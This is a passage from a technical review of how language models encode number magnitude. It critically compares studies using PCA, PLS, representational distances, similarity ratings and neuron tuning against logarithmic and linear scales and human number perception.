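| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 4.65 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 1.93 |
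| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 2.00 |

With PCA, every $\beta$ is far closer to 1 than to 10. AlQuabeh and colleagues describe the higher values as approaching linear spacing, but even 1.33 corresponds to an exponent of only 0.12. The values for Pythia and GPT-2 would mean that the number line almost stops getting longer. If each gap is 0.54 times the one before, all larger powers of ten together would take up only 1.2 times the last gap.

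The evidence is weakest for Llama 3.1 8B. Its main direction of variation barely orders the numbers, so its $\beta$ of 1.14 has little meaning. PLS found a well-ordered direction in the same model, with a correlation of 0.93, so the hidden states did encode the numbers' size, but something else varied more. At the equals sign the model has to prepare the first token of its answer, which need not reflect the size of the whole number.

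### Number length and the letter control

The grouping makes it hard to tell whether a projection encodes a number's size or its digit count. Suppose the projection depended only on digit count. The group from 1 to 20 would average 1.55 digits, the group around 100 would average 2.53, and the group around 1,000 would average 3.53. The gaps are almost equal, so $\beta$ would be about 1, as it would be for a logarithm. The Spearman correlation would also be high, about 0.97 for four groups of equal size, because most pairs of numbers come from different groups.

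The letter strings test whether length explains the results, since they have length but no numerical value. GPT-2 and Llama 2 ordered them poorly, which suggests that length alone does not explain the results for numbers. In Pythia, the results for letter strings were almost the same as for numbers, with a correlation of 0.89 against 0.94 and a $\beta$ of 0.53 against 0.54. Mistral also ordered the letter strings well and compressed them more than numbers.

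AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that numbers, unlike random letters, fall naturally along a line, because the first component explained more of the variance for numbers (31 to 60%) than for letters (16 to 24%). But this difference could also arise because the numbers are more alike in other ways, since they are made of only ten symbols and often share runs of 0s and 9s. Given the results of the control, length remains a serious explanation of the order and the compression in Pythia and Mistral.

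The index is noisy, but it is related to how accurately models compare numbers. In *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues measured $\beta$ with PCA in nine base models, which have had no instruction training. Models with less compressed number lines were more accurate.

### The effect of raw targets in partial least squares

PLS gave a higher $\beta$ than PCA in all six models. The bias that AlQuabeh and colleagues suspect in PLS can be severe, as a simple case shows. Suppose the hidden states record only which group a number belongs to, with one feature for each of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, all at right angles. Such a model has categories and no scale. The first PLS direction adds up the hidden states $h_i$, weighted by how far each target $y_i$ lies from the mean $\bar{y}$:

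$$w \propto \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})\,h_i \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad h_i \cdot w \propto y_i - \bar{y}$$

The four groups are therefore at −2,767.5, −2,677.5, −1,777.5 and 7,222.5. Their spacing is perfectly linear, with $\beta = 10$, and comes entirely from the targets. If the targets were logarithms, the same hidden states would give $\beta = 1$.

A high $\beta$ under PLS is therefore weak evidence for a linear scale. Mistral's 14.87 is also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 8.28 over repeated runs. Low values are more informative because fitting to raw targets favors a high $\beta$. Four models had values between 1.15 and 2.62, which suggests that their hidden states vary so much along a compressed scale that PLS finds it even when fitted to raw values.

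### Birth years in four groups

AlQuabeh and colleagues also asked two models for birth years and populations, and applied PLS to the hidden states at the question mark. For birth years, Llama 3.1 8B had a rank correlation of 0.84 and a $\beta$ of 0.50, and they interpreted this $\beta$ as high compression. The correlation in Llama 3.2 1B was only 0.03. For populations, the correlations in the two models were 0.63 and 0.62, which they considered too low for $\beta$ to be reliable.

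The $\beta$ of 0.50 for years cannot be interpreted on the same scale as the values for powers of ten, because here the hidden states were divided into "four equally sized groups" between the lowest and highest answers. If this means equal spans of years, a linear scale gives $\beta = 1$, and the logarithm of the calendar year would give about 0.93 for years from 1500 to 2000. A value of 0.50 would then indicate far more compression than a logarithm produces.

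If the groups contain equal numbers of people, $\beta$ also depends on when those people were born. Most famous people in Wikidata are recent, so the later groups would cover fewer years. For example, groups with average birth years of 1700, 1850, 1925 and 1962 are 150, 75 and 37 years apart, and a perfectly linear scale would give a $\beta$ of about 0.5. The birth-year result is compatible with several scales and doesn't favour a logarithmic one.

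### Distances between all pairs of 26 numbers

Cacioli avoided projections and measured the distance between every pair of hidden states, using the representational similarity analysis described at the start. His 26 numbers were 1 to 10, 15, the tens from 20 to 100, and 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. He placed each in five sentences such as "The number 30 is a quantity" and averaged the five hidden states. He then fitted the 325 distances with

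$$d(n_1, n_2) = a + b\,|f(n_1) - f(n_2)|$$

where $f(n)$ was $n$, $\ln n$ or a power $n^\gamma$ with $\gamma$ chosen by the fit.

At the best-fitting layers of Llama 3 8B, the logarithm explained 83 to 88% of the variance in distances between hidden states, while the raw value explained 14 to 32%. The logarithm fit better than the raw value at all 16 layers in the second half of both Llama and Mistral. It also fit better in Qwen2.5-7B, which was added later, but the fits were weaker. Qwen's $R^2$ reached about 0.54 before the final layer, where it was higher, so even at the best of the earlier layers the logarithm left nearly half of the variance unexplained.

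Cacioli chose numbers spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, which could favour the logarithm if both fits were always going to score well. The values below show how the two fits would score on his 26 numbers if the distances followed various scales exactly.

| Scale of the hidden states | R², logarithmic fit | R², linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Cube root | 0.78 | 0.79 |
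| Tenth root | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Logarithm | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Number of digits only | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3 8B, as measured | 0.83–0.88 | 0.14–0.32 |

The choice of numbers did not determine the result, because a linear scale would have given a logarithmic fit of only 0.35. Wide spacing between the numbers makes the two scales easier to distinguish. Noise that lowered the logarithmic fit from 1.00 to 0.85 would lower the linear fit from 0.35 to about 0.30, so Llama's scores are mostly what a logarithmic scale with noise would produce.

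The rank correlations rule out another linear account, in which the model encodes numbers as evenly spaced but the distances between hidden states level off. This can happen in many dimensions, and it would leave 1 and 500 hardly closer together than 1 and 1,000. If distance were any rising function of the difference $|n_1 - n_2|$, its Spearman correlation with that difference would be 1. Llama's was between 0.51 and 0.69 at these layers, compared with 0.93 to 0.96 for the difference in logarithms.

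However, the distances cannot distinguish a logarithmic scale from other strongly compressive scales. If the true scale were a tenth root, a logarithmic fit would still score 0.97, and an imperfect fit to real data could hide the shortfall. Cacioli therefore claims only that the distances are log-compressive.

His fitted exponent is also inconclusive. It was about 0.01 in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. At that value $n^\gamma$ is practically a logarithm, since $(n^\gamma - 1)/\gamma$ approaches $\ln n$ as $\gamma$ approaches 0. The exponent may be the same in every model because the fit hit a lower limit on $\gamma$. Compression stronger than a logarithm requires a negative $\gamma$, which AlQuabeh and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.54 for Pythia would imply.

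The sample is also small. The 325 distances come from only 26 points, so they are far from independent. Cacioli's permutation test accounts for this by shuffling the numbers, but it tests only whether the distances are related to the numbers, not whether a logarithm describes them better than another curve. From 20 upwards, every value except 150 has a single nonzero digit, so the results don't directly show how models encode numbers like 347, whose size depends on several digits.

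Hu and colleagues compared hidden states for the numbers 1 to 9 and found that compression can also depend on the task. On a compressed scale, 8 and 9 should be more similar than 1 and 2. This held for BERT in every task they tested. In the mathematical version of Qwen2.5, it held for "the number after" and for comparisons with "greater than", but not for "the number before" or comparisons with "smaller than". In both models, similarity fell steadily with numerical distance, but an evenly spaced scale would produce that too.

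### Durations and distances

Cacioli reports logarithmic spacing for 19 durations between one second and one year and for 14 distances between one metre and 1,000 kilometres. A logarithmic scale again fit better than a linear one throughout. For durations in Llama, a power law fit better than the logarithm at 9 of the 16 layers.

These results are weaker evidence about how models encode size than the results for plain numbers, because the expressions mixed units, and the unit word alone is a clue to the order of magnitude. If a model placed "second", "minute", "hour" and "day" at roughly even steps, distances would look logarithmic even if the model ignored the numbers in front of those words. Cacioli found low similarity between equal quantities in different units, which fits this explanation.

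### Controls for digits, tokens and frequency

In one of several controls on the plain numbers, Cacioli fitted the distances with both the difference in logarithms and the difference in digit count, to separate the effect of a number's size from that of its length. He reports partial $R^2$ values of 55 to 63% for the logarithm and 8 to 15% for the digit count, and concludes that digit structure has a real but secondary effect.

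A partial $R^2$ measures how much of the variance left unexplained by one predictor is explained by the other, so the two percentages are not shares of the same total. The logarithm explained 55 to 63% of the variance that digit count did not, while digit count explained 8 to 15% of the variance that the logarithm did not. Together with Llama's overall fit, these values imply that digit count alone would account for roughly two-thirds of the variance in distances. The logarithm adds to this because it separates numbers with the same digit count, such as 2 and 9 or 200 and 700.

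Tokenization seems to matter little in Llama 3, which splits only one of the numbers, and the single-token control changed the fit by only 0.006. Frequency was another possible explanation, because small numbers are more common in text. To test it, Cacioli matched the numbers with 26 nouns of about equal probability under the model. The nouns' hidden states showed no such gradient, and the distances between them correlated much more strongly with meaning (0.41 to 0.66) than with frequency (0.04 to 0.17). So the model probably does not space tokens by frequency in general, though frequency may still help explain why a number scale becomes compressed during training.

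The best fits still leave 12 to 17% of the variance in Llama's distances unexplained. Cacioli did not look for periodic patterns in the remainder, because he had planned to do so only if the smooth scales fitted very poorly. Similarity between numerals as strings could also explain some of it. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) reports that models mix string similarity with numerical similarity, and that context reduces this mixing but does not remove it.

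### Jumps at 10 and 100

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) tests number length more directly. It covers six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters and uses two narrower ranges, 4 to 20 and 70 to 130. For each range, Cacioli compared the distances between hidden states with the differences between the numbers' logarithms, and with those same differences plus 1 for pairs on opposite sides of 10 or 100. The table gives the highest Spearman correlation among the layers he focused on.

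| Model | 4 to 20, logarithm | With a jump at 10 | 70 to 130, logarithm | With a jump at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

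Adding the jump improved the match at every one of these layers in all six models. A jump of 1 is a strong assumption around 100, where the largest logarithmic difference in the range is only $\ln(130/70) = 0.62$. With this jump, 95 and 100 should lie further apart than 100 and 130. Distances that fit this pattern better than a smooth curve must depend heavily on number length. A jump at 15 made the match worse, and one at 150 improved it by at most 0.042.

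The steps between neighbouring numbers show the effect more simply. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 9 to 10 would be about 1.05 times the average of the other steps between 4 and 20, but in the six models it was 1.4 to 2.3 times that average. Llama 3 uses one token for 9 and one for 10, so a change in the number of tokens cannot be the whole cause of the larger step.

Between 70 and 130, linear and logarithmic scales are nearly the same, and both predict the distances poorly. From 1 to 1,000, a logarithm fits well, partly because a scale that steps up at each new digit resembles a logarithm over a wide enough range. The hidden states seem to combine such steps with some compressed ordering among numbers of the same digit length. From 4 to 20, logarithmic distance alone predicts well, and adding whether a pair of numbers crosses 10 explains only another 5 to 27% of the variance on average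 across layers.

### Why linear and logarithmic findings coexist

The best-known disagreement, between AlQuabeh and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, comes largely from the word "linear". Zhu and colleagues' linear probes predicted the logarithms of numbers, so their success is what we would expect if the model had a logarithmic scale, and it does not contradict AlQuabeh and colleagues' result. Cacioli tries to reconcile the two findings by arguing that a logarithmic scale is straight enough locally for linear probes to work. The argument is sound for short ranges, but Zhu and colleagues' numbers ran from 2 to 10 digits, and the approximation is unnecessary because their probes predicted logarithms.

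For studies that do predict raw values, the range decides how much a good score can show. Suppose that a hidden state's only information about size is $\ln n$, and that the test numbers are spread evenly between 0 and $N$. The best straight-line prediction of $n$ then has

$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n, \ln n)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(n)\,\mathrm{Var}(\ln n)} = \frac{(N/4)^2}{(N^2/12)\cdot 1} = 0.75$$

whatever $N$ is. If the range starts further from zero, the logarithm becomes straighter and the score rises.

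| Test numbers, spread evenly | R² of a straight line fitted to ln n |
|---|---|
| 0 to N | 0.75 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.992 |
| 1900 to 2000 | 0.99996 |

A probe for twentieth-century birth years could therefore score almost perfectly on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. The predictions would typically differ by about 0.2 years, far less than a real probe's errors.

The numbers Zhu and colleagues used would separate the two scales much better. On their mix of digit lengths, a single logarithmic coordinate would predict raw values with an $R^2$ of only about 0.30, and by symmetry a single linear coordinate would predict logarithms no better. Their probes for logarithms scored far higher, which rules out an evenly spaced line as the only code for size in those models. But digit count alone would also score 0.99 on this mix, so the result does not establish that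 the code is logarithmic.

The calculation so far assumes one coordinate, but a probe can combine many. If the number line bends as it passes through the activation space, the hidden state may also contain something like the square or the cube of the logarithm. With numbers spread evenly from 0 to $N$ and the first $k$ powers of $\ln n$ available, a linear probe for the raw value reaches

$$R^2 = 1 - 4^{-k}$$

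which is 0.75 for one power, 0.94 for two and 0.98 for three. A modest bend is thus enough for a linear probe to recover a nearly linear scale from a logarithmic one. The same hidden states could still look log-compressed to PCA, or to a comparison of distances, if most of their variation lies along the first coordinate.

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied sums and products of numbers below 100 in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B. For quantities such as the operands, their digits and the sum, the directions that separated different values spanned a median of nine dimensions. They compared six possible shapes for the hidden states, including a straight line. Whenever the evidence clearly favoured one shape, it was a torus or a ribbon, which they define as a helix whose radius changes with the value. A ribbon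 contains a coordinate that rises evenly with the number, so a linear probe could read the raw value from it even though the hidden states do not lie on a line.

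## Comparisons with human number perception, and why compression might arise

Researchers who find a log-compressed scale in a language model often compare it with human perception, where psychologists have discussed logarithmic scales since the nineteenth century. They also borrow an explanation from neuroscience, which is that a system with limited precision should use most of it for the values that occur most often.

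### Weber's law and Fechner's scale

Weber's law, which goes back to Ernst Heinrich Weber's work of 1834, holds that the smallest difference people can reliably notice is a fixed share of the size of the stimulus:

$$\frac{\Delta S}{S} = k$$

The constant $k$ is the Weber fraction. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can just barely tell 10 dots from 12 and 100 from 120, but cannot tell 100 from 105.

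Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2008), in *Log or Linear?*, credit Gustav Fechner with the first explanation, a logarithmic scale with the same imprecision everywhere. Dehaene (2007) gives a general version of this idea. The number $n$ produces a noisy value on an internal line, normally distributed with mean $q(n)$ and standard deviation $w(n)$. If $q(n) = \ln n$ and the noise is a constant $w$, the probability of correctly ranking two numbers with ratio $r$ has the same form as for two noisy probe readings:

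$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln r}{\sqrt{2}\,w}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Only the ratio matters, as Weber's law requires. But an evenly spaced line also obeys the law if its noise grows in proportion to the number. With $q(n) = n$ and $w(n) = wn$,

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r - 1}{w\sqrt{1 + r^2}}\right)$$

Answers from people or language models that follow Weber's law therefore don't show that the underlying scale is logarithmic. The shape of the noise could distinguish a linear scale from a logarithmic one, because noise that is symmetric on a linear scale is skewed on a logarithmic one. Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Response to Comment on "Log or Linear?"* that all measurements of this noise up to then, from behaviour and from the brains of monkeys and humans, supported the logarithmic model.

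### Digits and number lines

Educated adults almost never make mistakes about which of two digits is larger, and Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, asked how they do it. People might compare digits as they compare lengths, look up a stored fact for each pair, or count the gap between the two values. According to the Psychonomic Society's *More than a line*, people did worse when the digits were close together (2 and 3 rather than 2 and 8) and when they were large (7 and 9 rather than 2 and 4). Both effects follow if people compare noisy estimates of size, since 9/7 is a smaller ratio than 4/2, but stored facts alone would not predict either effect.

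Dehaene and colleagues tested the spacing of numbers more directly with 33 adults and children of the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with few number words and little schooling. A screen showed a line with 1 dot at its left end and 10 dots at its right end, and participants pointed to where other numbers belonged. The two practice trials used only the end points, so they didn't teach participants how to space the numbers in between. On average, participants treated 3 or 4 as the middle of the line, rather than 5 or 6, which is close to the midpoint of 3.2 on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10.

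In another block, the line ran from 10 to 100 dots. American adults did the same tasks, with English and Spanish number words instead of Mundurucu and Portuguese ones.

| Numbers shown as | Mundurucu | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 dots | compressed | linear |
| 10 to 100 dots | compressed | partly compressed |
| Sequences of tones | compressed | partly compressed |
| Words in the first language | compressed | linear |
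| Words in the second language | compressed overall, linear among the most educated | linear |

The most educated Mundurucu spaced Portuguese number words evenly but still compressed Mundurucu number words and small sets of dots. Dehaene and colleagues conclude that people's first intuition of number is logarithmic and that the linear number line is a cultural invention, perhaps learned through measuring and adding.

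In experiments with Western children, including Siegler and Opfer's from 2003, kindergarteners who place numbers on a line from 0 to 100 get the order right but might put 10 near the middle. Children start spacing numbers evenly between first and fourth grade, and later for larger ranges.

Other researchers dispute that these placements reveal an internal scale. *Fast or Slow?* (2015) cites a competing account that describes the children's data with two straight segments, one for units and one for tens. The same problem arises with language models, because steps at 10 and 100 can look like a logarithm over a wide range. *Money counts* (2025) describes the objection that people may solve the task by proportional reasoning, which requires neither a linear nor a logarithmic mental number line. Results with dots are mixed even among preschool children, according to *More linear than log?* (2022),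 which also cites a study of the Yupno of Papua New Guinea, whose adults placed every number at one end of the line or the other. *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group* (2012) adds that counting on fingers or body parts arranges numbers in spatial order without spacing them evenly.

A resemblance to "the human number line" is therefore a loose standard, because people's spacing varies with schooling, notation and task.

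### Similarity ratings from language models

Researchers can study how a model treats numbers without access to its hidden states by asking it for judgements. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999 between 0 and 1. They compared the ratings with two distances. One is the edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one numeral into the other, which is 1 for 100 and 200. The other, which they call log-linear, is

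$$d(x, y) = 1 - e^{-|\ln x - \ln y|}$$

apart from a tiny constant added to handle zero. The table gives the average $R^2$ for each distance and for both together. In two of the three versions of the prompt, the numbers stood inside "int()" or "str()", which programmers use to mark integers and strings of characters.

| Prompt | Log-linear distance | Edit distance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
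| Marked as integers | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Marked as strings | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

Edit distance adds 0.12 to the fit for plain numbers, about 0.08 when the prompt marks them as integers, and 0.21 when it marks them as strings. Replacing the log-linear distance with the absolute difference $|x-y|$ lowered the combined fit for plain numbers from 0.73 to 0.57.

This is good evidence that the ratings depend on ratios but much weaker evidence for a logarithmic scale inside the models. The term $e^{-|\ln x - \ln y|}$ equals the smaller number divided by the larger, so the formula predicts a similarity of 0.5 for 100 and 200 and 0.89 for 800 and 900. A model could produce such ratings by estimating this ratio when asked, regardless of how its hidden states space the numbers.

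Marjieh and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the end of the prompt to predict the log-linear distance and the edit distance between the two numbers. The log-linear probe's predictions correlated at 0.92 with log-linear distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The edit-distance probe's predictions correlated at 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with log-linear distance. At this point the model has processed both numbers and is about to output a rating, so the probes show what it has computed about the pair but not how it spaces individual numbers.

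Spelling also affected practical choices. For example, the researchers asked the models to replace a solution of 785 parts per million with the closer of two others, at 685 and 791. Llama 3.1 8B picked the wrong but similarly spelled option (here 685) in 37% of such questions with three-digit numbers and 47% with five-digit numbers. GPT-4o did so in 0.02% and 0.41%.

### Years seen from the present

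Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, applied the same method to years. Twelve models rated the similarity of all pairs of years from 1525 to 2524. The largest had 72 billion parameters, not counting two closed models of undisclosed size. The researchers expected the models to compress years more the further they were from the present, much as people's sense of a quantity gets coarser as it grows. They measured this with a reference distance based on the logarithm of each year's distance from 2025. The reference distance between two years is the difference between their logarithms if both years are on the same side of 2025, and the sum if they are on opposite sides.

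| Years | Gap in years | Reference distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1525 and 1625 | 100 | 0.22 |
| 2005 and 2015 | 10 | 0.69 |
| 1525 and 2015 | 490 | 3.91 |
| 2015 and 2035 | 20 | 4.61 |

The reference distance predicted the ratings better than edit distance or the ordinary difference in logarithms in six of the twelve models, though in one of those six it explained less than 4% of the variance. In two other models, none of the three distances explained any of the variance. The logarithm is almost linear between 1525 and 2524 ($R^2$ = 0.996), so the difference in logarithms is in effect a linear measure here.

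The comparison between years and plain numbers is more persuasive. When the prompt called the values numbers, ordinary logarithmic distance explained 71% of the variance in Llama 3.1 70B's ratings and reference distance explained 49%. When it called the same values years, the figures were 49% and 58%, so the word "year" changed the ratings in the expected direction. GPT-4o is an exception, because reference distance fitted its ratings best even for plain numbers.

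The last row of the table suggests another explanation. The formula places 2015 further from 2035 than from 1525, so it will better fit any model that simply treats past and future as separate groups. Li and colleagues did not test for this separation independently of the compression. They also fixed the reference year at 2025 for these fits. When they instead looked for the point where neighbouring years seemed least similar, five models had a fairly clear one, between 2010 and 2024.

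The researchers looked inside the ten open-weight models for neurons that responded more strongly to a value labelled as a year than to the same value labelled as a number. In several models, the average activity of these neurons was lowest near one particular year and rose on both sides of it. In the best-fitting layer of the largest Qwen2.5 model, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 explained 76% of the variance for past years. The researchers did not compare the logarithm with other curves in this analysis.

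These findings may conflict with the birth-year experiment by AlQuabeh and colleagues. If their four groups covered equal spans of time, Llama 3.1 8B compressed recent years, whereas in *The Other Mind* the distant past is compressed. The two studies used different tasks, and without knowing whether the groups covered equal spans, we can't tell whether the results conflict.

### Weber fractions in a comparison task

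Cacioli tested whether three models' choices follow Weber's law. He asked them which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", represents the larger quantity. The 1,500 questions covered five base values and six ratios from 1.05 to 3.00. He wrote the quantities in different formats so that the models could not just compare digits.

| Model | Correct answers | Weber fraction | 95% interval |
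|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.9% | 0.18 | 0.04 to 1.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.8% | 0.53 | not given |

For people the fraction is usually between 0.10 and 0.25. The estimates for Llama and Qwen fall inside this range, but their intervals are so wide that either model could be far more or far less sensitive than people. In both models, the ratio between the quantities predicted accuracy better than the absolute difference did, but in Mistral the absolute difference predicted it better.

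Llama's accuracy also follows a different pattern from that of a person with the same Weber fraction. With a Weber fraction of 0.20 and constant noise on a logarithmic scale, a person would be expected to answer about 57% of pairs correctly at a ratio of 1.05 and more than 99% at a ratio of 3. Llama scored 75% and 89%, much better than expected on the hardest pairs but worse on the easy ones. It is more likely that Llama usually converts "three dozen" to exactly 36 and sometimes misreads an expression, whatever the ratio, than that it makes noisy size estimates.

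Mistral's results show how much such tests depend on the prompt. It scored 50% on plain pairs of digits, such as 47 and 83, because it favoured one answer position. Cacioli attributes this to a faulty link between the model's number representations and its answers, but the form of the question is probably the cause. Mistral did well on the harder questions with mixed formats, and in Cacioli's intervention experiment, which also compared digits, both Llama and Mistral answered more than 97% correctly before any intervention.

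Llama and Mistral scored between 47% and 50% on durations and distances, which is no better than guessing. Cacioli treats this as evidence that representation and ability are separate, because the spacing between hidden states looked logarithmic for these quantities too. But the questions mixed units, as in "1 year" and "200 days", so a model could have a usable representation of duration and still fail to convert the units. He acknowledges that not running the planned single-unit version weakens his conclusion.

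The base version of Llama 3 8B, which had no instruction training, also scored 50% on the number questions, but its hidden states fitted a logarithmic scale as well as the trained version's did. So compression appears before a model learns to answer questions. The score is weak evidence of whether the base model can compare numbers, because the model could not follow the instructions.

### Neurons tuned to number

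In monkeys, individual neurons respond most strongly to a preferred number of items and less to others. Dehaene and colleagues describe these neurons' response curves as bell-shaped on a logarithmic axis. A neuron could also encode number monotonically, by responding more strongly (or more weakly) as the number increases.

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen looked for both kinds in 17 open-weight models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model sentences of the form "The number is 17" for numbers from 1 to 40 and recorded the responses of its feed-forward neurons. In every model, the best neuron's response correlated with the number at 0.68 or more on examples not used to select it.

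The response shapes the researchers found depended on how they chose neurons. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, they found only monotone neurons. A neuron that peaks at 20 and falls off evenly on both sides has almost no linear correlation with numbers from 1 to 40, so it ranks low. When they ranked neurons by the fit of a quadratic curve instead, they found bell-shaped neurons in every model. These made up as much as 43% of the 30 best neurons in the largest Llama model, but none of the 30 best in most of the Qwen models.

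However, the second method probably overcounts bell-shaped neurons. It classes a neuron as bell-shaped if a quadratic curve fits its response better than a straight line by more than 0.15 in $R^2$ and peaks between 5 and 36. A response of $1 - e^{-n/5}$ rises quickly, levels off and never falls. The method would still class a neuron with this response as bell-shaped, because a quadratic fits it better than a line by about 0.32 and peaks near 27. The Llama neuron that peaks near 18 really is bell-shaped. Wu and colleagues warn that the exact share of bell-shaped neurons depends on the thresholds.

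They also tested whether the bell-shaped neurons respond to size or only to certain digit tokens. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, these neurons' response curves for numerals and for number words correlated at 0.59 to 0.70 on average, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. The bell-shaped neurons in these families therefore carry some information about size that does not depend on notation. In most Qwen models, the correlation was below 0.55.

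More generally, according to the audit, a resemblance to the brain can come from how the neurons are selected. In one model, neurons that looked highly selective for a concept lost about two-thirds of their selectivity on new examples. A mixed population of neurons is also compatible with a smooth scale, because a weighted sum of many bell-shaped responses can rise steadily with the number.

### The efficient-coding account

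Dehaene and colleagues suggest that evolution may have favoured a logarithmic code because it covers several orders of magnitude compactly and with the same relative precision throughout. Efficient-coding theory makes this idea precise by relating the spacing of a code to how often each value occurs.

Wu and colleagues derive the result for numbers. Suppose a model stores the number $n$ as a position $\phi(n)$ between 0 and 1, with equal noise at every position. It can then distinguish more values near $n$ where $\phi$ rises steeply. If training rewards telling numbers apart in proportion to their frequency $p(n)$, the best code maximizes

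$$\int p(n)\,\log \phi'(n)\,dn \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \int \phi'(n)\,dn = 1$$

The solution is $\phi'(n) \propto p(n)$, so the position of a number is the share of all number mentions that are no larger than it. Equal steps along the line then cover equal probability. If frequencies follow a power law, $p(n) \propto n^{-\alpha}$, the positions on a line from 1 to $N$ are

$$\phi(n) = \frac{n^{1-\alpha} - 1}{N^{1-\alpha} - 1}$$

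As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes $\ln n / \ln N$. A logarithmic scale is therefore best if a number's frequency is inversely proportional to its size.

Cacioli counted about six million mentions of the integers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. He found $\alpha = 0.773$, which gives an exponent of about 0.23. The exponent he fitted to the distances between hidden states was 0.01, which makes the scale practically logarithmic. The next table shows how much of a line from 1 to 1,000 each power of ten would take up.

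| Scale | 1 to 10 | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Predicted from α = 0.773 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| Logarithmic | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The frequencies predict strong compression, but clearly less than a logarithmic scale has. AlQuabeh and colleagues' measurements also indicate strong compression. An exponent of 0.23 corresponds to a scaling index $\beta$ of 1.69, while PCA gave values from 0.54 to 1.33. Cacioli writes that any $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1.5 produces approximately logarithmic compression. That range is too broad under the rule above, because $\alpha = 0.5$ gives a square-root scale.

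Several things could cause the mismatch. OpenWebText is not these models' training text, and a single power law does not account for the extra mentions of round numbers, which make up most of Cacioli's test numbers above 10. The steps at 10 and 100 and the possible lower limit on his fitted exponent may also contribute.

The assumption about what training rewards matters even more. With the same noise and the same frequencies, a code that minimizes squared errors in the number itself has

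$$\phi'(n) \propto p(n)^{1/3}$$

and an exponent of $1 - \alpha/3$, or 0.74. If it minimizes squared relative errors, the spacing becomes

$$\phi'(n) \propto \left(\frac{p(n)}{n^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

and the exponent is $(1-\alpha)/3$, or 0.08. The last case is nearly logarithmic for a wide range of frequency laws, so a logarithmic scale could reflect a need for relative precision more than the statistics of the text. A model trained to predict the next token follows none of these goals exactly, and it has thousands of dimensions in which to store a number.

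Cacioli also tested whether the models represent small numbers more precisely than large ones. He defined precision as the inverse of the distance between the hidden states of neighbouring test numbers and predicted that it would fall as numbers grow. It did in Llama but not in Mistral or Qwen. This is a poor test of efficient coding, because consecutive integers get closer together on a logarithmic scale as they grow, so the inverse distance between them rises. His test numbers were also unevenly spaced.

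His comparison with people is also doubtful. He compares the models' exponent of 0.01 with human exponents, the lowest of which is 0.33, for brightness, and concludes that the models compress more than any human sense. But if the human number line is logarithmic, as Dehaene proposes, its exponent is 0, and human number perception compresses just as much.

Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation for years, suggesting that the training text already gives them an uneven structure. They tested this by comparing years in three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. The reference distance fitted best in two of the three, with an $R^2$ of 0.64 and 0.57, and edit distance fitted best in the third. Because the vectors come from trained networks, this test can't distinguish structure in the text from structure that networks tend to add.

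Cacioli calls his evidence correlational because he did not change how often numbers appear in any model's training data. Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues did not do so either. Researchers could test the rule of equal probability directly by training otherwise identical models on texts in which numbers follow different frequency laws. If the rule holds, models trained with $\alpha = 0.5$ should space numbers by their square roots, and models trained with $\alpha = 1$ should space them by their logarithms.

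## Steering the quantity a model states

Heinzerling and Inui tested whether a model relies on a magnitude direction when it states a number, which the spacing of hidden states does not show. They shifted the hidden states of names along such directions and recorded the model's answers. The answers usually rose and fell with the shift, but by very uneven amounts, and answers about other quantities often changed too.

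### How the pushes work

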